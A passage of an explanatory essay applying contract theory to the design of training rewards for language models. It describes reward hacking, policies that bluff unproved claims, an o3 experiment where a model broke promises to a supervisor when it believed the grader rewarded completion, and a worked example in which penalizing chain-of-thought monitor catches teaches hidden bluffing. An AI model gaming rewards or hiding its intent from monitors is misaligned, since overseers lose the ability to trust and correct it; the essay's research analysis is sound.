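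The control was a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the starting $p$, whether or not the proof was valid. At the start, the lottery and the checker gave the same average reward, so an agent with fixed skill would have no reason to treat them differently. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five checker runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse. This counts against the static model but not against incentive theory as a whole, because a contract model in which the agent could invest in skill would also distinguish the two rewards.

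The second failure is an early dip in runs just above 1. "Correct" is the right verdict for correct programs, and because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of program, learning to say it there makes the model say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov derived a condition for a single step to increase honesty:

$$\tilde p\,r\;>\;b+s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Without the last term, this is the earlier rule with $\tilde p$ in place of $p$.

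$\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards items where the model still gives both verdicts. $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of $h(1-h)$, the factor from the two-answer case, over the buggy and the correct programs, where $h$ is the probability that the model says "buggy". The model loses $c$ for calling a correct program buggy, and $s$ measures how strongly an update on one class of programs affects the other. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the last term fades. On the depth-2 puzzles, honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to 84–94% and then recovered. When the researchers removed correct programs from training in one code run, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

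Third, too high a reward for honesty backfires, even though the trainer may have no wages to pay. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%.

These results suggest starting with a high reward and cutting it later. On the depth-3 puzzles, a model first trained on valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs at a reward where the same model, trained at that reward from the start, fell to 4–15%. In Guruganesh and colleagues' model, the cut works because the agent is slow to react. In these experiments, it works because the model has become good enough for honesty to be the better strategy at the lower reward. The experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters and no more than 200 steps, so the numerical thresholds may not hold for larger models.

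### Does the policy have to want the reward?

A worker usually knows the contract and wants the money, whereas a training update can change a policy that neither knows its reward function nor wants a high score. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). If a trainer rewards a robot for putting away trash, he argued, the update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those may concern trash and have nothing to do with reward. Selecting for high reward doesn't mean the resulting policy aims at reward, because the selection equally favors aiming at anything that always accompanies reward, such as a tidy room. He gave the example of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

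Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that a policy that understands the world and chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that only tries to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent should therefore favor the reward-seeking policy over time. Others answered that a policy may never explore the cases where completing the task and getting the reward require different actions. Turner noted that he had not analyzed models that start from language pretraining, as today's language models do.

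Economists could reply that the dispute doesn't matter, because if the policy behaves as if it wanted the reward, the theory predicts its behavior, whatever happens inside. Wang and Huang defend their model this way, and the threshold in the bluffing experiments gives the reply some support. But contract theory is mostly useful for predicting what happens when the contract changes, and two policies that behave identically under one reward may respond differently to another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how far an agent's behavior responds to its contract instead of assuming that it chooses the best action.

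Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents describing what the automated grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. The other version reversed these preferences.

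The model then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers had first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right party in each case.

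The late copy responded to a description of the reward much as a worker responds to the terms of a contract, although the fine-tuning involved no reward. This counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim, in which training leaves policies indifferent to what the grader rewards. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else. The difference between the two copies also limits the "as if" reply. Treating both copies as reward-seeking agents would have predicted the late copy's response fairly well but greatly overstated the earlier copy's, even though both came from the same training run.

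## Which evaluation signals belong in a training reward?

A trainer can collect several kinds of evidence about an answer and has to decide which of them the reward should depend on. Tests may show whether a program works, a grader can mark each step of a proof, and a second judge can score the whole answer again. The answer's length and the model's stated confidence are easy to record. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and may reveal how the model reached it.

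Contract theory answers a closely related question about which signals a contract should depend on. Suppose a contract already depends on a performance measure $x$, and the principal could also observe a signal $y$. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that $y$ allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that $x$ does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

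### The principle and its proof

Let $f(x,y\mid a)$ be the joint density of the two signals when effort is $a$. The signal $y$ adds nothing if this density splits into two factors,

$$f(x,y\mid a)=g(x,y)\,h(x,a),$$

so that effort appears only in the factor without $y$. Statisticians then call $x$ a sufficient statistic for the pair $(x,y)$ with respect to $a$. Once they know $x$, the odds of each value of $y$ are the same whatever the agent did.

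The best contract satisfies the same condition as before, now with the joint density:

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x,y))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y\mid a)}{f(x,y\mid a)}.$$

If the density splits, the last fraction equals $h_a/h$, which does not contain $y$, so pay depends only on $x$. Otherwise, the fraction varies with $y$, so pay must too.

Holmstrom proved both directions by altering a contract. If $y$ adds no information about effort beyond $x$, any contract that uses $y$ can be replaced by one that pays a fixed amount for each $x$, chosen to give the agent the same expected utility as the uncertain payment did. Since the odds of $y$ given $x$ don't depend on effort, every effort level is worth as much to the agent as before, and its choice doesn't change. But a risk-averse agent accepts a smaller payment if it is certain, so the principal saves money by ignoring $y$.

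If $y$ is informative, the principal can improve on the best contract based on $x$ alone. For a given $x$, some values of $y$ are stronger evidence of effort than others. The principal can raise pay by a small amount $t$ for those stronger values and lower it for the rest, keeping average pay the same. The incentive to work rises in proportion to $t$, while the cost of the added risk rises in proportion to $t^2$, so for a small enough $t$ the gain exceeds the cost, however noisy $y$ is. Holmstrom concluded that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties, provided it costs nothing.

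Accident insurance gives an example of an uninformative signal. Suppose a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the damage once one happens. The accident is then evidence about the driver's care, but the size of the bill is not, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest. Similarly, if a model's care affects only whether its program has a bug, and not how many tests the bug breaks, the number of failed tests gives no further evidence of its care once we know the program failed.

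### A signal the agent cannot affect

Under accounting's controllability principle, an agent's incentives should depend only on factors the agent can control. Taken literally, this would exclude some valuable signals, because a signal can be useful for its information about the luck in $x$ rather than about effort.

In the earlier linear example, $x=a+\varepsilon$ and the luck $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $x$ be a salesperson's results and $y$ an index of regional demand, which the salesperson cannot affect at all. Let $y$ have mean zero, the same variance as $\varepsilon$, and a correlation of 0.8 with it. On its own, $y$ contains no information about effort. Together with $x$, however, it changes the evidence:

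$$\frac{f_a}{f}=\frac{x-a-0.8\,y}{0.36\,\sigma^2}.$$

The principal should therefore pay for $x-0.8y$, which deducts the best estimate of the luck, so the salesperson earns less for the same sales when demand is strong. The remaining noise has variance $(1-0.8^2)\sigma^2=0.36\sigma^2$. With the earlier values ($c=1$, $r=2$, $\sigma^2=0.5$), $rc\sigma^2=1$, so the best incentive strength under Holmstrom's formula, $1/(1+rc\sigma^2)$, rises from 0.50 to $1/1.36$, or about 0.74. Effort rises by the same amount, the cost of risk falls from 0.125 to 0.097, and the total gain rises from 0.25 to 0.37.

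Holmstrom's 1979 machine repairman is another case. Suppose the machine also has a part that the repairman doesn't maintain, which lasts half a unit of time on average, the same as the parts he does maintain. The principal still wants effort $a=\tfrac12$ from him and leaves him as well off as before.

If the principal sees only the time $x$ until the breakdown, Holmstrom's formulas give a payment of $4x^2$, which averages 0.50. If she also learns which part failed, she pays $x^2$ when a maintained part fails and $(x+\tfrac12)^2$ when the other part does, and the average falls to 0.375. If she could see effort, she would pay 0.25, so knowing which part failed removes half of the extra cost of hidden effort. A similar signal in training would be a log that records whether a test failed because the program was wrong or because the test machine crashed.

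### What a signal is worth

Holmstrom's informativeness principle covers signals that are free, and it doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, which matters once checking costs money. Holmstrom also warned that an informative signal may not help if the principal has restricted herself to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones.

To compare signals, Holmstrom used the statistician David Blackwell's method, which ranks one signal above another if adding noise to the first would produce the second. The better signal is then at least as useful for any decision. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some purposes. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a criterion that ranks more of them by comparing how widely the likelihood ratio $f_a/f$ varies under each signal. If the ratio has the same mean under both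 signals but is more spread out under one, the principal can use that one to induce the same effort at lower cost. In the demand example, adding $y$ raises the variance of the ratio from $1/\sigma^2$ to about $2.8/\sigma^2$. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, explain that the two rankings can differ because a statistician wants to estimate something, whereas a principal wants to control an action and can do without information that doesn't help her do that.

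Limited liability makes the difference extreme. Consider again the risk-neutral agent with no money to lose, whose effort costs 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the principal pays a bonus only when some event occurs, and the event has probability $P_H$ with effort and $P_L$ without it. The smallest average payment that makes the agent work is

$$\frac{10}{1-P_L/P_H},$$

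so she should reward only the event that is the strongest evidence of effort. Rewarding success costs her 20 on average.

Suppose an inspector also reports after each success, favorably 90% of the time if the agent worked and 45% if it idled. A success with a favorable report has probability 0.72 with effort and 0.18 without, and rewarding only that event cuts the average payment to 13.3. Now suppose the inspector instead reports only after failures, favorably 60% of the time if the agent worked and 30% if it idled. A failure with a favorable report has probability 0.12 with effort and 0.18 without, so it is still evidence of idleness, and the principal would not pay for it. She already pays nothing for a failure, and limited liability stops her from paying less, so the report doesn't help her even though it is informative about effort.

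*Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* reaches a matching result for a model with two outcomes. When limited liability binds in that model, the ranking of signals depends on how strongly effort raises the chance of success and on the likelihood ratios in only the high outcome.

Demougin and Fluet showed that, under some conditions, a risk-neutral agent with limited liability should receive a single bonus for the most favorable result and nothing extra for any other. If the evidence consists of $n$ independent checks, the agent should earn the bonus only by passing all of them, so an agent that fails one check should receive the same pay as one that fails ten.

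A reward that requires a program to pass every test has the same form, but a trainer saves no wages by withholding partial credit, and withholding it may lose information. If a policy passes each of ten independent checks half the time, it passes all ten in one of every 1,024 answers on average. With 512 answers per training step, as in the length experiment, many steps would contain no rewarded answer.

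More precise measurement can also weaken incentives. *The value of informativeness for contracting*, by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, studies a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. The best contract is a call option, which pays the amount by which the result exceeds a threshold. Less noise makes the option cheaper for the principal, but extra effort raises the agent's pay only if the result is above the threshold. If the threshold is one unit above the expected result and the noise is normal, the chance of that is 31% when the standard deviation is 2 and 16% when it is 1. Halving the standard deviation therefore roughly halves the incentive, unless the principal changes the contract.

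Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, question the principle because Holmstrom's proof considers small changes in effort, while an agent may be more tempted by a different kind of action. In their example, a manager can invest in a sound project, shirk, or invest the firm's cash in a hopeless project that he finds interesting. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about whether he shirked, but it is worthless if the hopeless project is the real temptation, because he would come to the office for either project.

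A strict test requires a signal to help distinguish the intended action from every alternative. A signal that passes can still have no value, because several alternatives may tempt the agent at once, and a payment that makes one less tempting can make another more so. Such exceptions provably require an exact coincidence in the numbers, so a signal that passes the test is almost always valuable.

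### Signals for training

Informative signals help a trainer too, but information about luck and information about the work have different effects.

Using a signal about luck to adjust scores makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. With the correlation of 0.8 above, 36 adjusted scores are as precise as 100 unadjusted ones. A signal about the work can change the average direction. If a rater gives sound answers and bluffs the same average score, the average update favors neither, however many answers the trainer samples. If sound answers average 0.1 higher on a second signal, adding that signal to the reward shifts the average update toward them, even if each reading is very noisy.

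Task difficulty is a signal about luck. A policy normally doesn't choose its prompts, so the trainer can safely subtract an estimate of a prompt's difficulty from every score on it. The update rule described earlier does this by subtracting the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Subtracting difficulty is less safe if the policy influences what it works on. In his lecture, Holmstrom advises against removing the effect of the oil price entirely from oil executives' pay, because this would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, an AI agent that picks its own subtasks and gets extra credit for difficult ones could learn to pick needlessly difficult ones.

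Outcome checks, such as tests and answer keys, are often the best evidence about the work. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that these checks need problems with known answers, and that many give feedback only at the end of a long solution. A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning, and a checker's records cannot show which errors it accepted.

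Step-by-step grades can fill some of this gap. They add information beyond the outcome if careful solutions tend to get better grades than careless ones with the same final result. Developers train some graders to estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, and others to judge whether the step itself is correct. The first kind probably adds less once the trainer has checked the final answer, while the second can still distinguish a sound proof from a lucky guess.

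Liu and colleagues find that step graders are often better than whole-answer graders at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, when reliable step grades are available. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where whole-answer rewards sometimes work better and step graders can lead to severe reward hacking, perhaps because they have too few labeled steps to learn from. The way the trainer combines the grades may also contribute. If she adds them up, a policy can double its reward from 8 to 16 by splitting ten steps graded 0.8 into twenty with the same grade, without proving anything more.

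An answer's length can be informative once the trainer has a rater's score. The rater in Wang and colleagues' experiment overvalued length by a factor of about three, so the longer of two answers with equal scores was probably worse. Rewarding length directly would be a mistake, but the trainer could deduct about two thirds of the score gain that came from length and keep the third that reflected real quality.

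Stated confidence is useful in a training reward only if the trainer also checks the answer. If the reward just rises with confidence, a policy can learn to express certainty about everything. If the trainer instead deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the average deduction is smallest when the stated probability is accurate. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average deduction is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$ for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

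A second judge helps less the more its errors resemble the first judge's. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality plus an error of variance 1. If the errors are independent, the average score has an error variance of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.9. In the demand example, the same correlation was very useful because $y$ measured only luck, so the principal could subtract it. Here both judges measure quality, so the trainer can't subtract their shared error without also subtracting the quality.

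*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the informativeness principle to decide when to call an automatic verifier again. The value of the next verdict is the information it adds about the correct label, given the verdicts already collected, divided by its cost. If five independent verdicts are each wrong 35% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 24% of the time. If each is wrong 65% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 76%. In the paper's simulations, the benefit of voting disappeared when all the verdicts shared the same errors.

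The chain of thought may be the most informative signal, because it can contain evidence of how the policy reached its answer. When a program passes its tests, it is hard to tell from the code whether the policy solved the problem or recognized the tests and wrote code to fit them, but the reasoning before it may show which happened. The informativeness principle therefore seems to favor including the chain of thought in the reward.

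### When rewarding a signal changes its meaning

Holmstrom met the difficulty with this advice at 23, before he became an economist, while working for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate. He was collecting data from its factories for a planning model that would guide how the company divided its investment funds. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans enough money. This, along with the data's uneven quality, made him doubt the data, and he suggested abandoning the project. He proposed small models to help each factory with its own planning, and these had some success. Staff had less reason to distort figures that no longer determined their budget.

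The informativeness principle takes $f(x,y\mid a)$, the density of the signals given the action, as fixed. But an agent may also have some way, $m$, to change $y$ without changing the work, so the true density is $f(x,y\mid a,m)$. A trainer who studies the answers of an untrained policy sees how $y$ relates to quality before anything has rewarded $m$. Once $y$ enters the reward, training reinforces whatever raises $y$, and $m$ may be easier to learn than better work.

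This doesn't refute the theorem, because faking is another action that the principal should have included. But it makes Chaigneau and colleagues' stronger requirement the relevant one for training. If a bluff can reproduce a signal perfectly, the signal can't distinguish that bluff from honest work, however well it identified the policy's earlier bluffs.

Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes, the last of which the policy controls. They also warn that a reward model's accuracy on test sets may not predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. Likewise, the correlation between two judges' errors on ordinary answers may be lower than the correlation later in training, since training favors answers that both judges overrate.

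An invented example shows how training can affect a monitor, a program or model that reads the chain of thought for signs of bad behavior. A policy can either make an honest attempt, which earns 0.7 on average, or bluff by making an unproved claim, which earns 1. Before training, it bluffs half the time. Its chain of thought mentions the bluff in nine out of ten cases, and the monitor catches those. Those are the open bluffs in the table, and the rest are hidden. The rows for trained policies use the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.25$.

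| | Honest | Open bluff | Hidden bluff | Share of bluffs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Monitor ignored | 23% | 69% | 8% | 90% |
| Open bluffs lose 1 point | 72% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Monitor outside the reward, unproved claims earn 0.5 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 90% |

Penalizing open bluffs makes the policy more honest, but it also makes hidden bluffs almost five times as common as before training, because they still receive the full reward. A trainer who relied on the monitor would see bluffing fall from 45% to 4%, when the true rate is 28%. In the last row, the trainer uses the monitor only to discover that bluffing is rewarded, and then lowers the reward for unproved claims. Honesty is nearly as high as with the penalty, hidden bluffs are rare, and the monitor still works.

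Baker and others found in 2025 that training models against monitors that read their reasoning can lead the models to hide their intent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

However, the worst result in the table comes from a trainer who keeps a working monitor out of the reward and does nothing about what it finds. The better result in the last row requires another way to fix the problem, and the obvious one, raising the reward for honesty relative to unproved claims, has side effects. When that reward was too high, Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began to call correct programs buggy. If no other remedy exists, penalizing open bluffs may be better than ignoring them.

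The risk also depends on how often the policy, before training, bluffs without mentioning it. If it did this once in ten million answers instead of once in twenty, training would probably never sample a hidden bluff, and the penalty would leave hidden bluffs extremely rare. But a trainer could hardly verify such a low rate with the monitor, which by definition misses hidden bluffs. She would need expensive checks on a sample of answers.

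The case for rewarding a signal is strongest when the policy can change it only by doing better work. Task difficulty meets this condition if the policy doesn't choose its tasks, and a thorough outcome check comes close. The chain of thought fails it most clearly, since a policy can leave out a sentence about bluffing and still bluff. The trainer also has more to lose by rewarding the chain of thought, because few other signals could replace it as evidence of how the policy reached its answer.

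Even if graders never see the chain of thought, training on the answers could still change what it mentions, because the same parameters produce both. The trainer also selects for hidden bluffs if she discards every run in which the monitor finds bluffing and keeps the first one that looks clean, although a handful of such decisions exerts far less pressure than 300,000 scored answers.

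## What happens when only part of the work is measured?

Some qualities matter to the principal but can't be measured well enough to reward. An exam can test spelling but hardly curiosity, and a test suite can show that a program runs but not that another programmer could maintain it. Rewarding the measurable part can then change how the agent does the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem through the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the exam. A footnote cites a 1989 newspaper story about a South Carolina teacher who went further and gave her geography students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

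### One bonus for two tasks

Let $a_1$ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which the exam measures, and $a_2$ her effort on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Both are set to zero at the effort she makes on a flat salary, so a negative $a_2$ means that she puts less effort into higher-order thinking than she did then. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. Otherwise the teacher would put no effort into higher-order thinking on a flat salary, and a bonus would have nothing to displace.

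Suppose the cost of departing from her usual effort is

$$\tfrac12\left(a_1^2+a_2^2+2\gamma a_1a_2\right),$$

with $\gamma$ between −1 and 1. If $\gamma$ is positive, the tasks compete, because more effort on one makes extra effort on the other costlier. If it is negative, they help each other. The exam result is $x=a_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the teacher earns $\alpha x+\beta$. She adjusts each effort until its marginal cost equals what it pays:

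$$a_1+\gamma a_2=\alpha,\qquad \gamma a_1+a_2=0.$$

The solution is $a_1=\alpha/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $a_2=-\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma^2)$, so when the tasks compete, any positive bonus reduces the unmeasured effort. If a unit of effort is worth $B_1$ or $B_2$ to the school, the total gain after the costs of effort and risk is

$$\frac{\alpha(B_1-\gamma B_2)-\tfrac12\alpha^2}{1-\gamma^2}-\tfrac12r\sigma^2\alpha^2.$$

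Setting the derivative to zero gives the best incentive strength:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{B_1-\gamma B_2}{1+r\sigma^2(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

The table takes $B_1=1$, $B_2=2$ and $r\sigma^2=1$. Effort and gains are changes from a flat salary.

| γ | Best bonus | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
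| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At $\gamma=0.5$, each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit of effort that is worth twice as much, so the best bonus is zero, even if the exam is perfectly accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk. If the school considered only basic skills, it would choose a bonus of 0.5. The value gained and lost on the two tasks would cancel exactly, leaving 0.17 in extra effort cost and 0.125 in risk, a loss of about 0.29. In the last row the formula gives a negative bonus, which would penalize good exam results, but a teacher can easily lower her students' scores, so the school should pay no bonus.

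A trainer can average away noise in the score, so noise gives her no reason to weaken incentives. With no cost of risk, the formula becomes $B_1-\gamma B_2$, so the competition between tasks still favors a weaker reward. In training, the unrewarded effort comes from the starting policy. For example, a policy that already writes readable code can lose that readability when training rewards only passing tests.

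### Remedies beyond the size of the bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. In their model, the contractor divides a single stock of attention between speed and care, and a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all of his attention to speed. With a fixed price, he is willing to supply a certain amount of attention and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he divides it as the homeowner wishes. The fixed price is therefore the best contract even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

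The training equivalent of a fixed wage is giving every answer the same score, which produces no expected update. In practice, a designer can leave a skill out of the reward, or weight it lightly against the KL penalty, and use instructions to tell the policy how to balance its work. This may make sense when the policy already has the skill and follows instructions well, but it can't teach anything new.

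Another remedy is to divide the work between agents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with two identical employees, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The employee with measurable work gets stronger incentives and works harder. A developer could likewise train one copy of a model strongly on programs that tests can check and keep the copy that explains the results to users closer to its starting policy. But some qualities can't be assigned to different agents, as Holmstrom and Milgrom admit. A worker who makes parts can always trade care for speed, and the code that must pass the tests is the same code that must be readable.

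Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, asked when several copies of one model with different rewards can produce something that no single reward could elicit. In their model, the designer's reward can use only coarse features of the output. Suppose she wants a reading list that is half theory papers and half experimental papers, but her reward can depend only on how much theory and how much experiment the list contains. A survey article counts 0.6 toward each. Ten papers split evenly score 5 and 5, while ten surveys score 6 and 6, so any reward that favors both features leads a single copy to list surveys. If the designer instead rewards one copy for theory and another for experiments, she can merge their lists into the one she wanted.

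Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that combining outputs helps only through one of three mechanisms. The one in this example is joining narrow outputs into a broader one. They illustrated all three with GPT-5.4 and two other OpenAI models on a small task of this kind. They gave the copies different goals through prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to copies trained on different rewards.

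The employer can also forbid activities that compete with the job. Suppose an hour on the job is worth 1 to the firm, and $t$ hours of private business are worth $2\sqrt t$ to the employee. If he earns a commission of 0.8 per hour worked, he spends 1.56 hours on private business. This is worth 2.5 to him, more than the 1.56 of lost work, so the firm should allow it. If the commission is only 0.4, he spends 6.25 hours, which are worth only 5 to him, so the firm should forbid it. Restrictions should therefore be tightest where performance is hard to reward, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. They cite evidence that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Firms can restrict their own staff more easily. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom give two explanations for this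 pattern, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

A trainer can withhold internet access from the policy or make the test files unreadable. This is often easier than detecting misuse, much as it is easier for an office to ban private calls than to limit them to 2% of working hours. By the same logic, a policy should have fewer tools and permissions when its reward captures less of what matters. These restrictions also block some useful activities. For example, removing internet access to stop a policy from searching for leaked answers also stops it from searching for documentation.

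### When optimization never stops

Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent stops when the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a robot that keeps going. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot makes this reward as high as possible.

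If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero.

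The loss in this example is limited because the floors are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete reward eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. The floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition tends to hold when each attribute brings less and less benefit as it grows. They also assume that the robot optimizes without limit, whereas trainers normally stop after a certain number of steps and often add a KL penalty. The result therefore describes what eventually happens, and the reward may work well for a long time before then.

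If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, all gains in reward would be real gains, but this requires identifying a large and mostly unknown set of attributes to protect. A more practical remedy is to keep changing the reward. The person observes the current state, rewards the attributes that bring the most value for the resources they use, and changes the selection before it becomes outdated. In the example, she would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

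Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this gives steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and the person intervenes often enough. If the robot can waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. For developers, the remedy would mean training in short rounds and examining samples closely between them. This requires someone who can recognize the unmeasured qualities in a sample, even if no program can score them.

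### Wang and Huang's argument that neglect is inevitable

Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that, under any finite evaluation, an optimized agent will neglect whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation reports fewer dimensions than quality has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. They add a fifth axiom, about tools, later.

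The principal values dimension $i$ at $w_i$. The agent divides a budget of effort $B$, such as computation, among the $N$ dimensions, and effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it maximized $\sum_i\tilde w_i\,g_i(e_i)$, with effective weights

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures dimension } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

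Here $r_i$ is the positive weight the evaluation gives to dimension $i$, and $\lambda$, the alignment gap, is how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's values, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

Every unmeasured dimension gets less effort than it would in the ideal division. In the agent's best division, $\tilde w_i\,g_i'(e_i)$ has the same value $\mu$ in every dimension, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving effort. In the ideal division, $w_i\,g_i'(e_i)$ is likewise the same everywhere. Suppose an unmeasured dimension got at least its ideal effort. Its marginal product would then be no higher than in the ideal division, and because its effective weight is $1-\lambda$ times its true weight, $\mu$ would be at most $1-\lambda$ times its ideal value. Every other unmeasured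 dimension would then also get at least its ideal effort. Each measured dimension would get more than its ideal effort, because its effective weight is more than $1-\lambda$ times its true weight and its marginal product would have to be lower than in the ideal division to match $\mu$. Total effort would therefore exceed the budget, which is impossible.

Wang and Huang prove a strict shortfall only for the case where all dimensions have the same production function. The argument above holds without that restriction, as long as every dimension gets some effort. Otherwise, an unmeasured dimension might get zero effort both ideally and in practice, and so have no shortfall.

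### Calculating the distortion in advance

Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, to predict which qualities a policy will overdo or neglect. The example below has three equally valuable qualities, $\lambda=0.5$ and $g_i(e)=\sqrt e$, so effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| Quality | Evaluation weight $r_i$ | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
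|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4 | 2.5 | 33% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1.25 | 33% | 19% |
| Completeness | not measured | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

The example contradicts one of their corollaries, according to which a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets more than its ideal effort. Accuracy has an index of 1.25 but gets too little effort, because style has a higher index and draws on the same budget. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on its index relative to the others. The index also doesn't rank effort across dimensions that differ in value, since a very valuable unmeasured quality may still get more effort than a trivial measured one.

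Adding measures does not automatically solve the problem either. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that reward models trained on separate ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness push a policy to improve all of them at once, which makes it harder for poor answers to score well. But trainers usually add such ratings with fixed weights. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fixed sum can steer training toward the attributes that are easier or rewarded more often, even when every attribute is meaningful. In the example, accuracy likewise gets too little effort, although the evaluation overweights it.

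The $r_i$ may also be difficult to find. Wang and Huang propose computing them from the gradients of the reward model, but a reward model takes text as input and has no separate input for accuracy or completeness. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index that instead estimates how well a set of test probes covers each dimension. Nadaf also compared two ways of judging which internal components matter in two widely used reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. One method reads off how much each component adds to the score, and the other swaps the component's activity between a better and a worse answer and measures the change in score. The two methods' rankings were weakly negatively correlated in one model (−0.26) and nearly uncorrelated in the other (−0.03). Nadaf did not test the gradient method, but these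 results suggest that developers should check any $r_i$ by changing one quality of an answer and scoring it again. Wang and Huang recommend this check for reward models whose internals are not accessible.

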